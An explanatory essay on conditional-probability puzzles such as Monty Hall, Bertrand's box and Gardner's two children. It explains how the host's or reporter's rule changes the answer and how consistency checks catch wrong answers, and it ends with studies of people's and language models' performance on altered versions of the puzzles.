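The mirror question is about the report you didn't get. If the host had opened door 2 instead, what would be the probability that the car is behind door 1?

Some people reason that two closed doors are left, so each has a one-half chance of hiding the car. That reasoning gives door 1, the contestant's pick, a one-half chance whether the host opens door 2 or door 3. He always opens one of them, so by the law of total probability, door 1 must have had a one-half chance before he opened anything. But the car was equally likely to be behind any of the three doors, so door 1's chance was 1/3.

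This check works without knowing q. The law of total probability weights the two answers by how often the host opens each door, but if both answers are one half, their average is one half whatever the weights. The table gives coherent answers for three hosts.

| Host | Opens door 3 | Door 1, if he opens door 3 | Door 1, if he opens door 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens door 2 if he can (q = 0) | 1/3 of shows | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
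| Chooses at random (q = 1/2) | 1/2 of shows | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Opens door 3 if he can (q = 1) | 2/3 of shows | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| *"One half" to both questions* | *Any share* | *1/2* | *1/2* | *1/2* |

Anyone who gives the player's first choice a one-half chance of winning when the host opens door 3 must give it zero chance when he opens door 2. A host who opens door 3 whenever he can will open door 2 only when the car is behind door 3. Few people who answer "one half" have this host in mind, and asking them about door 2 is a quick way to find out.

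The mirror question also gives a minimum size for the error. The two correct answers average 1/3 for every possible host, so at least one of them is 1/3 or less. An answer of one half to that question is therefore too high by at least 1/6.

The same argument that exposes the wrong answer can also solve the puzzle. If the host has no preference between doors 2 and 3, their numbers make no difference and the two answers must be equal. Since they average 1/3, each must be 1/3. Gill, who learned this proof from Boris Tsirelson on Wikipedia's discussion pages, considers it the most elegant one.

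### A sure loss for the contestant

Suppose a ticket pays $6 if the car is behind door 1. At the start of the show, the contestant gives door 1 a one-third chance, so they regard $2 as a fair price and sell the ticket to a bookmaker for $2. After the host opens a door, the contestant gives door 1 a one-half chance, so they regard $3 as fair and buy the ticket back.

| | Car behind door 1 | Car behind another door |
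|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | +$2 | +$2 |
| Purchase of the same ticket | −$3 | −$3 |
| Net result | −$1 | −$1 |

The contestant loses a sixth of the ticket's value in every show, whichever door the host opens and wherever the car is. The bookmaker doesn't need to know the host's habits.

The bookmaker can make all the bets before the host opens a door, which answers the objection that changing your mind between two bets isn't inconsistent. He still buys the original ticket for $2, but he also sells the contestant two conditional tickets for $3 each. Both pay $6 if the car is behind door 1. One counts only if the host opens door 2, the other only if he opens door 3, and the bookmaker refunds the price of the one that doesn't count. Together, the conditional tickets pay exactly what the original pays, but the contestant buys them for $3 after the refund and sells the original for $2.

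### Three prisoners

An older puzzle has the same structure. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and the jailer knows which two. One prisoner asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be executed. Once the jailer answers, only two prisoners could still go free, so the one who asked may think his chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

Falk (1992) shows that if the prisoner's chance rose to one half whoever the jailer named, he could get the same benefit by imagining the conversation. The other two prisoners could do the same, which would give each of the three a one-half chance of going free. Those chances sum to 1.5, but they must sum to 1 because exactly one prisoner will go free.

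The same test works for the Monty Hall problem. Before choosing a door, a contestant can imagine picking each of the three in turn. Someone who believes the host's action always raises the chosen door's chance to one half would have to give all three doors a one-half chance.

### Bertrand's box

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published this puzzle in 1889. Three identical boxes each have two drawers, with one coin in each drawer. One box contains two gold coins, another contains two silver coins, and the third contains one of each. You choose a box at random, open one of its drawers at random and find a gold coin. What is the probability that the other coin is also gold?

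The silver box is impossible, which leaves two boxes, so the tempting answer is again one half. To see what it assumes, let q be the probability that the mixed box shows its gold coin. The gold box always shows gold, so:

P(both gold, given gold) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = 1/(1 + q)

If you open a drawer at random, q is 1/2 and the answer is 2/3. Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox* reproduces a shorter solution by the mathematician Émile Borel. Three drawers contain gold coins, you are equally likely to have opened any of them, and two of the three are in the gold box.

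One half is right if q is 1, which would happen if someone who knew the contents opened the drawer and showed you gold whenever the box had any. A lone answer of one half is therefore coherent here too, but this time it is the lowest coherent answer, because 1/(1 + q) ranges from 1/2 to 1.

The mirror question is how likely both coins are to be silver if you find a silver one. If the answer is one half for both metals, the coins match with probability 1/2 whatever the first drawer shows, so they must also match with probability 1/2 before you open it. But two of the three boxes contain matching coins, so that probability is actually 2/3. Someone who keeps one half for gold would have to say that finding a silver coin makes a second one certain.

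This is mathematically the same as the Monty Hall problem, with the mixed box in the role of door 1. If you find gold, the probability that you have the mixed box is q/(1 + q), as before. You can find either metal in the mixed box but only one in each of the others, just as the host can open either of two doors if the car is behind door 1 but only one if it is elsewhere.

### Was Bertrand's own solution right?

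Bertrand asked how likely you are to have chosen the mixed box. Before you open a drawer, the probability is 1/3. Whatever coin you find, he wrote, only two cases remain, and one of them is the mixed box, so the probability seems to become 1/2. He then asked how just opening a drawer could raise it from 1/3 to 1/2, and concluded that the reasoning had to be wrong.

To make the mistake obvious, Bertrand imagined 300 boxes, 100 of each kind, with one drawer open in each. The gold boxes show 100 gold coins and the silver boxes show 100 silver ones. The mixed boxes show some of each, so you should expect fewer than 200 gold coins, more than half of them from gold boxes. Bertrand stopped there without calculating the exact share. If the mixed boxes show about 50 gold coins, the share is about 100 out of 150, or 2/3.

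In *Bertrand's Boxes*, Downey calls this solution "right for the wrong reason". He thinks Bertrand's question implies that opening a drawer can never change a probability, but finding gold raises the probability of the gold box from 1/3 to 2/3. It can also change the probability of a mixed box. Downey gives each box three drawers. One box holds three gold coins, another holds three silver, and the mixed box holds two gold and one silver. Finding gold then raises the probability of the mixed box from 1/3 to 2/5.

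Downey doesn't work out what happens if you find silver. The silver box always shows silver, while the mixed box shows it a third of the time, so the probability that you have the mixed box falls from 1/3 to 1/4. You find gold with probability 5/9 and silver with probability 4/9, so the weighted average is 5/9 × 2/5 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/3, which matches the original probability. Finding gold can therefore raise the probability that you have the mixed box, as long as finding silver lowers it.

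The law of total probability rules out a rise in *both* cases, but an answer of one half requires such a rise in the original puzzle. Bertrand seems to have meant this, because he wrote that two cases remain "whatever coin one finds". Downey's criticism applies to the question about opening a drawer if you read it by itself, but Bertrand's argument as a whole is valid.

### Gardner's two children

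The boy-or-girl problem comes from Martin Gardner's 1959 column in *Scientific American*. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? The puzzle assumes that each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and that one child's sex doesn't affect the other's.

With the older child listed first, the four equally likely families are boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl. Gardner ruled out girl-girl and answered that the probability of two boys is 1/3. Many people say one half, because the other child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. Grünwald and Halpern write in *Updating Probabilities* that this puzzle reportedly drew more responses than any other in vos Savant's column except the Monty Hall problem.

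Gardner later took back his answer. Khovanova (2011), in *Martin Gardner's Mistake*, quotes his correction, in which he wrote that the answer depends on how someone obtained the information. He gave two possibilities:

- Someone draws up a list of two-child families with at least one boy and picks Mr. Smith from it at random. The answer is then 1/3.
- Someone picks Mr. Smith at random from *all* two-child families. He says "at least one is a boy" if he has two boys, and "at least one is a girl" if he has two girls. If he has one of each, he flips a coin to decide which to say. The answer is then 1/2.

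In the coin-flip version, only half the fathers with one of each say "at least one is a boy", so there are as many of them as fathers of two boys. Let r be the probability that a father with one of each mentions the boy. Half of all families have one of each, so:

P(both boys, given "a boy") = (1/4) / (1/4 + r/2) = 1/(1 + 2r)

Gardner's original answer corresponds to r = 1 and his coin flip to r = 1/2. The formula assumes that every father of two boys says "at least one is a boy". Khovanova also considers a father who brags about his sons. He would say so if he had two, so when he says "at least one is a boy", the probability of two boys is zero. Another father plays down his sons and mentions a girl if he has one, so he must have two boys when he says "at least one is a boy".

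If fathers of two boys make the statement with probability s, and fathers of one boy and one girl make it with probability r, the answer becomes s/(s + 2r), which can take any value from 0 to 1. Without a reporting rule, any of these answers to Gardner's question is coherent.

### One half passes the mirror test

The mirror question is how likely both children are to be girls if the father says "at least one is a girl". The table assumes that every father makes exactly one of the two statements.

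| Father with one of each | Both boys, given "a boy" | Both girls, given "a girl" | Same sex, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always mentions the girl (r = 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Flips a coin (r = 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always mentions the boy (r = 1) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *"One third" to both questions* | *1/3* | *1/3* | *1/3* |

Two of the four families have children of the same sex, so the answers have to average 1/2. Answering "one half" to both questions passes this test, and is right if the father flips a coin. Gardner's original answer fails if given to both questions, because it implies that only a third of two-child families have children of the same sex.

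But passing doesn't prove that one half is right. If fathers mention a boy whenever they have one, the correct answers are 1/3 and 1, so someone who answers "one half" to both questions is wrong both times. The tester can't discover this by asking more questions about the sexes of the children, and would have to ask what a father with one of each would say.

### Asking the parent

One third is the right probability that both children are boys if someone asks a parent of two, "Is at least one of them a boy?" and the parent truthfully answers "yes". Vos Savant used a version of this in 1991. A shopkeeper has two beagle puppies and doesn't know their sexes. You want a male, so she phones the person bathing them, asks whether at least one is male, and is told yes.

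The person replying has no choice about which sex to mention. Three of the four equally likely pairs lead to "yes", and one of them has two males, so the answer is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. One half now fails the product rule, because it would make the probability of two male puppies 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 instead of 1/4.

One third passes the mirror test here. The test applies only to reports that exclude each other and cover every case, so the alternative to a "yes" to "Is at least one a boy?" is a "no" to the same question. The probability of two boys is 1/3 after "yes" and zero after "no", so the average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4, which matches the probability before the question was asked. A "yes" to "Is at least one a girl?" also makes the probability of two girls 1/3, but it can't serve as the alternative report because a pair with one of each gives "yes" to both questions.

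Gardner's column also included a Mr. Jones, whose older child is a girl. Everyone agrees that the probability that both his children are girls is 1/2. The older child is either a girl or a boy, so this information works like the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### The walk and the critics

Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, analyzed a family of puzzles like this one. In their best-known example, Mr. Smith, who has two children, is out walking with a boy he introduces as his son. If he chose at random which child to bring, the other child is a boy with probability 1/2, because a father of two boys would certainly bring a boy, while a father of a boy and a girl would do so only half the time. If fathers in his culture always take a son on walks when they have one, the probability is 1/3.

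Nothing we see on the walk distinguishes the two cases. Bar-Hillel and Falk conclude that a model of such a puzzle has to include how we got the information as well as the information itself. For the walk, that means listing which child came along as well as the sexes of both children.

Nathan objected in 1986 to applying mathematics to problems too vaguely worded to have a solution. He recommended first checking that a problem has a unique formal answer. *How To Solve Probability Teasers*, a reply to Nathan, points out that real-life problems are seldom so well specified. Gardner's question has no single answer until someone supplies the reporting rule, but a person who meets Mr. Smith on a walk still has to decide what to believe.

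### A boy born on a Tuesday

At a puzzle convention in 2010, Gary Foshee said that he had two children, one of them a boy born on a Tuesday, and asked for the probability that he had two boys. In *The Irksome Tuesday Boy Problem*, Eastaway thinks Foshee probably said "one" but should have said "at least one".

The answer that spread online was 13/27. Each child can be either sex and born on any of seven days, which makes 14 equally likely types of child and 196 equally likely two-child families. Of these families, 27 include a boy born on a Tuesday, and 13 of the 27 have two boys.

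This is the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but Khovanova shows that it is wrong for other reporting rules:

| How you learn about the boy | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|
| You ask a random father of two whether he has a son born on a Tuesday, and he says yes | 13/27 |
| You find a father with at least one son, and he tells you the day on which a son was born (choosing at random if he has two) | 1/3 |
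| A father chooses one of his children at random and tells you the child's sex and day of birth | 1/2 |
| You find a father with a child born on a Tuesday, and he tells you that child's sex (choosing at random if both were) | 1/2 |

Under the rule in the second row, Bertrand's argument shows that 13/27 is wrong. Someone who answers 13/27 when the father names Tuesday would give the same answer for any other day. The father always names exactly one day, so the probability would have to be 13/27 before he named any. But at that point we know only that he has at least one son, so the probability is 1/3.

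Khovanova makes the same point in an imaginary argument with someone called Jack. Jack accepts that the answer is the same whichever day the father names. She then asks about a father who mumbles the day so Jack can't hear it, and one who can't remember it. Jack must then answer 13/27 even for a father who says only that he has a son. His answer would also depend on the length of the week, and would be 19/39 if the week had ten days.

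The yes-or-no question avoids this contradiction because a father can say yes to more than one day. Each of the seven days gets a "yes" from 27 families, which makes 189 in total, but only 147 families have a boy. The difference is the 42 families with two sons born on different days, which the total counts twice.

### When ruling out cases gives the right answer

The tempting answers to Monty Hall and Bertrand's box come from a method that often works. You list the possible cases, cross out those that what you learn rules out, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. For example, if you learn that a die shows more than 3, you cross out 1, 2 and 3 and give each of the other numbers a one-third chance.

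Grünwald and Halpern examine when crossing out cases after a report gives the right probabilities. It does so if, and only if, the report was equally likely in every case it leaves open. This condition is called coarsening at random, and it was already well known to statisticians who work with missing data.

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, show how this can fail even for a fair die. Someone rolls the die out of your sight and tells you that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Crossing out 5 and 6 gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. But suppose that the only other thing they could have told you was that the result is 3, 4, 5 or 6. After a 3 or a 4, both statements are true, so they choose one at random.

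In 6,000 rolls, they say "1, 2, 3 or 4" about 3,000 times. Those reports include all 1,000 of the 1s but only about 500 of the 3s. After this report, the probability of a 3 is therefore 1/6, and the probability of a 1 is 1/3.

In the Monty Hall problem, when the host opens door 3, the car must be behind door 1 or door 2. If it is behind door 2, he is certain to open door 3. Crossing out door 3 is therefore correct only if he is also certain to open it when the car is behind door 1, so q, the probability that he does so, must be 1. By the same reasoning, when he opens door 2, crossing it out is correct only if q is 0. Since q can't be both 0 and 1, the method fails for at least one of the two doors, and it fails for both if the host chooses between them at random.

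This is a special case of a general result. Suppose someone might give you either of two reports that overlap, meaning that both are true in some cases. Grünwald and Halpern prove that crossing out cases can't be right for both reports unless the probability of being in the overlap is 0 or 1. If reports never overlap, crossing out cases is always right, which is why it works for Mr. Jones and the beagles.

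In the boy-or-girl problem, "at least one is a boy" and "at least one is a girl" are both true of families with one of each. If r is the probability that someone describing such a family uses the first statement, then crossing out girl-girl and treating the remaining cases as equally likely is correct only if r is 1. Doing the same with boy-boy after hearing the second statement is correct only if r is 0. Gardner got 1/3 by this method, which also leads people to one half in the Monty Hall problem.

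Crossing out can still be correct when there are more than two overlapping reports. Suppose the host opens a door before the contestant picks one, choosing at random between the two doors with goats. The chance that he opens door 3 is one half whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the condition holds. If he does open door 3, each of the two closed doors has a one-half chance of hiding the car. Grünwald and Halpern's equations show that choosing at random is the only rule for this host that makes crossing out correct whichever door he opens.

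In the ordinary show, the contestant's pick prevents the host from opening door 1, so the fact that door 1 is still closed tells the contestant nothing. Door 2 could have been opened and wasn't, which makes it more likely to hide the car. (If the host doesn't know where the car is and reveals a goat by luck, he follows a different rule, and one half is right.)

### When nobody knows the rule

A contestant who doesn't know how the host chooses could assume that he has no preference, which gives the usual answer of 1/3 for the contestant's own door. Van Ommen and colleagues reach the same answer without that assumption. They look for the probabilities that have the lowest expected penalty in the worst case. When the penalty is squared error, these are 1/3 for the contestant's door and 2/3 for the other closed door.

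The guarantee is easy to verify. When the car is behind the contestant's door, which happens a third of the time, the total squared error over the two closed doors is (2/3)² + (2/3)² = 8/9. The rest of the time, it is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9. The average is 1/3 × 8/9 + 2/3 × 2/9, or about 0.44, whatever the value of q.

A contestant who always gives each closed door one half has an error of 0.5 in every show. Whatever the host's habit, this is worse than the average error of 0.44 from giving one third to the chosen door and two thirds to the other. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, one half is exactly right after door 3 opens, but the larger error after door 2 opens outweighs that advantage. A contestant who knew this habit could bring the average error down to about 0.33 by still answering one half after door 3 opens, since they would know that the car is behind door 3 whenever door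 2 opens.

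## What people and language models answer to these puzzles

Most people who are new to these puzzles answer 1/2. Bar-Hillel and Falk gave 53 students the three-card problem, a version of Bertrand's box problem in which each box becomes a card and its two coins become the colors of the card's two sides. Thirty-five students gave the intuitive answer, 1/2, and only three gave the right one, 2/3.

Researchers often test people on the Monty Hall problem by asking which door they would take. In an experiment by Granberg and Brown, 12 percent of participants switched at first, and 55 percent did so after 50 rounds of the game. Granberg tested students in Brazil, China, Sweden and the United States for *Cross-cultural comparison of responses to the Monty Hall Dilemma* (1999). Students in all four countries tended to stick with their first decision, whether sticking or switching was right.

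Sticking with the first door isn't always a mistake in the Monty Hall problem. In *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, Mueser and Granberg (1999) point out that most early versions didn't state the rule the host follows, and that people may treat him as an opponent who wants to keep the car. If he offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the car, everyone who switches loses.

According to Mueser and Granberg, people who stick with their first door very often explain that the remaining doors are equally likely. Suspicion of the host doesn't explain this answer of "one half". *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003) reports an experiment that varied the numbers of doors and prizes. Participants divided the number of prizes by the number of unopened doors, so two prizes and five closed doors would give each door 2/5. Probabilities calculated this way always add up to the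 number of prizes, as they should.

In the same study, practice with a card game made people more likely to switch but didn't improve their understanding of the probabilities. So someone can switch every time and still believe each remaining door has a one-half chance. This is consistent, because at even odds switching is no worse than staying.

### Asking people for the warden's rule

In Mueser and Granberg's version of the three prisoners problem, a warden tells Dick that Harry will be executed, which leaves Dick and Tom as the only prisoners who could be pardoned. One half would be the correct answer for Dick's chance of a pardon if the warden named Harry whenever he truthfully could.

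In 1990, Ichikawa and Takeichi tested whether people had such a warden in mind by either telling participants the warden's rule or having them specify it themselves. According to Mueser and Granberg, Ichikawa and Takeichi concluded that beliefs about the warden could not explain the answers.

Asking for the rule also provides the information needed for a consistency check. If someone agrees that each prisoner starts with a one-third chance and that the warden chooses at random when he has a choice, an answer of one half contradicts those assumptions, as it does in Monty Hall when the host chooses at random. If people's stated rules don't explain their answers, this check would probably have caught some of those answers.

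Other experiments from the same period raised doubts about whether people who got the puzzle right had reasoned correctly. Many of them reasoned that Dick already knew the warden would name somebody, so the name couldn't affect his chance. When the researchers specified a warden who favored Harry or Tom, these people reasoned the same way, even though it now gave the wrong answer.

### What makes people switch for a good reason

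In *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem*, Krauss and Wang looked at people's reasons as well as their choices. In their rewritten version of the problem, they left out the number of the door the host opened, encouraged people to take the host's point of view, had them consider every possible position of the car, and asked them to count games instead of estimating probabilities.

*Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang (2003)* gives the original study's results. In the control group, 3 percent of the 67 people gave a correct justification, compared with 38 percent of the 34 people who had the help of four combined changes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed.

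Leaving out the door number may also make the problem mathematically easier, because the host's habits don't affect how often switching wins over all games, but they do matter once the text says he opened door 3.

### Bad arguments for the right answer

Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that many experts also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They list more than 20 books, articles, videos and websites that do so. One common argument, which they call "probability concentration", goes like this:

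1. Your door, door 1, has a one-third chance of hiding the car, so the other two doors share a two-thirds chance.
2. The host is not allowed to open your door.
3. You therefore learn nothing about your door when he opens door 3 and shows a goat, and its chance stays at one third.
4. The whole two-thirds chance now belongs to door 2.

The conclusion is right for the standard game, but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. If the host opens door 2 or door 3 at random and happens to show a goat, door 1's chance rises to one half, even though he still wasn't allowed to open door 1. If he had revealed the car, door 1's chance would have fallen to zero, so seeing a goat has to raise it.

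A stronger version of the argument replaces step 2 with the fact that you knew the host would show a goat. This rules out the host who opens a door at random. The argument still fails if the latch on door 2 is stiff and the host avoids that door whenever he can. It also fails if the car was more likely to be behind some doors than others, as in Fallis and Lewis's example, where the initial chances are 1/3 for door 1, 2/15 for door 2 and 8/15 for door 3.

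The table gives the chance that the car is behind door 1 after the host opens door 3 and shows a goat.

| Version of the game | Correct chance | "He couldn't open my door" | "I knew he would show a goat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Host opens door 2 or 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/3 | Doesn't apply |
| Host avoids door 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Unequal initial chances | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

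In the last row, the contestant should stay. The car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 in 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/30 of games. The car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 in 2/15 = 4/30 of games. So when he opens door 3, the car is behind door 1 in 5 out of 9 games.

Another popular argument is that switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three. Fallis and Lewis accept this as a reason to switch if you have to decide before the host opens a door. Once he has opened one, the argument can mislead you. If the host avoids opening door 2 when he can, a player who always switches still wins two thirds of all games, but only half of those in which the host opens door 3. A computer simulation that counts every game doesn't show this difference.

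The argument works if we add that, in the standard game, nothing distinguishes door 2 from door 3 in advance, so switching must be equally good whichever of them the host opens. Fallis and Lewis prefer to ask how likely the host was to open door 3 given each possible position of the car, because this also works when the doors differ.

You could argue that the popular arguments follow the standard rules but leave out some steps to save space. Fallis and Lewis consider this too generous, because the missing steps are most of the proof and few readers could supply them. They also think the bad reasoning carries over to everyday problems. Suppose your keys are equally likely to be in your pockets, your backpack or your car, and you're too tired to go out to the car. If they aren't in your pockets, the chances for the backpack and the car both rise to one half, even though you were never going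 to look in the car.

A consistency check on the standard puzzle can't detect any of this, because the answers 1/3 and 2/3 sum to 1 and door 1 has the same chance before and after the host opens a door, as it should. With the host who avoids door 2, the stronger argument even passes the mirror test. It gives door 1 a 1/3 chance whichever door he opens, and those answers average 1/3. Both answers are wrong, since the correct chances are 1/2 after he opens door 3 and 0 after he opens door 2. Detecting these errors requires asking how often this host opens door 3.

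### Language models on unfamiliar puzzles

Some language models also produce right answers with faulty reasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi marked the reasoning of their seven models separately from the final answers. Google's Bard was right 59 percent of the time across their 12 tasks, but about two fifths of its right answers came with faulty reasoning, compared with about one seventh of GPT-4's. One Monty Hall answer from the smallest Llama 2 model included the statement that staying would lose and switching would win, but ended with the conclusion that the choice didn't matter.

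Those models are now several generations old. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, 16 configurations in all, and asked every question four times. Fifty of the problems were standard exercises from a university textbook. The other 20 had a tempting wrong answer, and many were reworded versions of classic puzzles.

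Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84. Reasoning usually helped a lot on these problems but made little difference on the standard ones.

The researchers also compared some famous puzzles with disguised versions. Apart from Simpson's paradox, the models solved nearly all the originals. The disguises lowered accuracy by more than 20 percent on average, even though they were meant to preserve each problem's structure. The true effect could be larger, because some of the stronger models still recognized the original.

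In a third experiment, the researchers added a wrong suggestion to each of the counterintuitive problems.

| Suggestion added to the problem | Average relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer that people tend to give | 11% |
| The same answer with a faulty explanation by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer and explanation from another model | 34% |

Every configuration lost some accuracy, and reasoning did not clearly prevent the loss. The last row is a bad sign for using one model to check another's work, because a checker that reads the first model's explanation may adopt its mistake. It would be safer to have the checker solve the problem before it sees the explanation.

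With only 20 counterintuitive problems, one bad question can shift the scores noticeably, and at least one answer key depends on an assumption the text leaves out. The companion collection, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), includes a version of the boy-or-girl problem set in a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids. A thief puts two plants in a bag, and Bob sees that one of them is a petunia. The task is to find the probability that both are petunias.

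The official answer is 1/2, which assumes that Bob was equally likely to see either plant if the thief took one of each. If Bob would always have noticed a petunia when there was one, the answer would be 1/3, the same answer Gardner first gave to the two-children puzzle. A model's answer of 1/3 could come from repeating Gardner or from assuming a different reporting rule, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

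### The golden sheep

The altered Monty Hall problem avoids this ambiguity. Behind the three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep that its billionaire owner would pay a fortune to get back. The contestant wants the golden sheep and can recognize it, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the others to show a sheep, choosing at random if both hide sheep. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. Should they switch doors?

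The table follows 600 games, with each prize behind the contestant's door in 200 of them.

| Behind the contestant's door | Games | Host shows the ordinary sheep | Staying then wins | Switching then wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Car | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

If the contestant has the golden sheep, the host has to show the ordinary sheep, because he never reveals the car. If the contestant has the car, the host shows either sheep with equal probability. If the contestant has the ordinary sheep, the host can only show the golden one. When the ordinary sheep appears, staying therefore wins 200 times out of 300, so the contestant should not switch.

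In the original game, the host avoids the prize the contestant wants, which makes the other closed door more likely to hide it. Here he avoids the car, and he could have revealed the golden sheep. Because he didn't, there is evidence that the golden sheep is behind the contestant's door.

Several models answered "switch", which is right for the original puzzle but wrong for this one. The mistake resembles an intuitive error, because different models give the same wrong answer to a problem that looks familiar.

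A consistency check can catch this error. Suppose a model gives the memorized answer that the contestant's own door has a 1/3 chance of winning. The tester then asks what that chance would be if the host had shown the golden sheep, and the answer is obviously zero. The two answers have to average 1/3, the chance before the host opened a door. Since one is zero and the host sometimes shows the golden sheep, the other must be higher than 1/3.

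### Other altered puzzles

Several studies have found similar failures on other puzzles. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed details in 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 versions with different answers from the originals. The leading models solved nearly all the originals. OpenAI's o3 solved 60 percent of the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58 percent and GPT-4o 30 percent.

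*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on 97 famous puzzles and on versions simple enough to answer with common sense. All the models did much better on the original puzzles. Some of their wrong solutions to the easy versions copied the original solution almost exactly. In other cases, the reasoning included parts of the original solution but the final answer was still right, so checking only final answers would have missed the problem.

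Riddles can mislead language models even when they aren't famous. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that were worded like riddles but had a plain, literal answer. The models looked for a trick in about half of these questions, compared with 83 percent of the genuine riddles.

### Changing the reporting rule

A correct answer to Monty Hall can come from a sound argument, a bad argument or memory, but these produce different answers when the tester changes the host's rule. A solver who always gives switching a two-thirds chance is wrong when a host who opens a door at random happens to show a goat, and when a host who avoids door 2 opens door 3. A solver who always says "one half" is right in both cases but wrong about the standard game. To get all three right, and the golden sheep too, a solver needs a method that takes the host's rule into account.

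Part of this test works without an answer key. The tester can describe two hosts, one who flips a coin when both other doors hide goats and one who opens door 3 whenever he can. Both must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but the second is more likely to open it if the car is behind door 1. So after door 3 opens, the car is more likely to be behind door 1 with the second host than with the first. Anyone who gives the same probability for both hosts is wrong about at least one of them.

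Failing an altered puzzle doesn't prove that the solver relied on memory, because they may have missed the change in the text. Asking them to restate the host's rule before answering would help show which happened. The tester should also include some unaltered puzzles, because a solver who has learned to expect a twist could otherwise do well by rejecting every famous answer.

New versions will also stop working once they become well known. The golden-sheep problem and its solution are already public, so a future model could memorize "don't switch". A tester could then change the problem so that the host recognizes the golden sheep and shows the ordinary one whenever he can. The host would show the ordinary sheep in all 200 games in which the contestant has the car, and staying and switching would be equally good.

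## Wrong answers that no consistency check can catch

Changing the host's rule exposes a solver who ignores the rule. A solver who pays attention to the rule but has the wrong one in mind is harder to catch, because all of their answers may fit together. The reason is general:

1. A consistency check uses only relations that hold in every probability model, such as the complement rule.
2. Answers calculated from a single probability model satisfy all of these relations.
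3. This is true whether or not the model fits the situation.
4. Therefore no consistency check can distinguish answers from a wrong model from answers from the right one.

The second premise holds because a model gives every outcome a probability, and each answer is a sum of those probabilities or a ratio of two sums. Even a perfect check therefore shows only that some model could produce the answers that pass it.

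### A host who opens a door by accident

*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) describes a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens one of the other two doors, which happens to have no car behind it.

Suppose a solver pictures this host while answering the standard problem. The contestant has picked door 1, and the host is equally likely to open door 2 or door 3, wherever the car is. That gives six equally likely cases:

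| Car | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Goat | Goat |
| Door 2 | Car | Goat |
| Door 3 | Goat | Car |

The host reveals the car in two of the six cases, so the solver gives that outcome a probability of 1/3. He reveals a goat in the other four. The car is behind door 1 in two of those four, so the solver gives door 1 a probability of 1/2 after seeing a goat.

These answers even pass the mirror test, which catches most people who say "one half". The solver gives door 1 a chance of 1/2 whether the host shows a goat behind door 2 or door 3, but also allows for a third report, in which the host reveals the car and door 1's chance falls to zero. Each report has a probability of 1/3, so door 1's average chance after the report is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as its chance at the start.

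The solver no longer thinks that the bookmaker who bought a ticket on door 1 for $2 and sold it back for $3 has a sure win. The solver expects to lose $1 in the two thirds of shows in which a goat appears and to keep the $2 in the one third in which the car does, so the bets are fair on average. In the real show the solver would lose $1 every time, but the bookmaker can be certain of that only by knowing that the host never reveals the car.

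In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) wrote both versions of the puzzle as short programs. The Monty Hall program draws the car's position at random, draws the host's door by a rule that depends on where the car is, and then discards the cases that conflict with what the contestant saw. The Monty Fall program leaves out the middle step. The first program gives the contestant's door a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and the second gives it 1/2. Both follow the rules of probability, so a solver who runs the wrong one gets the wrong answer without making a mistake in the calculation.

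Rosenthal suggested that people who distrusted vos Savant's answer may have been thinking of the accidental host. If so, they were consistent. But in the three prisoners experiment, people's beliefs about the warden didn't explain their answers, so his explanation probably accounts for only some of the letters she received.

### D'Alembert's cases

In *Croix ou Pile*, an article for the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*, d'Alembert asked for the odds of getting heads at least once in two coin tosses. The usual answer is 3 to 1, because three of the four equally likely combinations include heads. D'Alembert doubted this, arguing that the game ends if the first toss is heads, so there are only three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails then tails. Counting these as equally likely gives a probability of 2/3 instead of 3/4. He later printed objections from Necker, a mathematics professor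 from Geneva, in another article, *Gageure*. Cut the Knot's *d'Alembert's Misstep* explains the standard solution.

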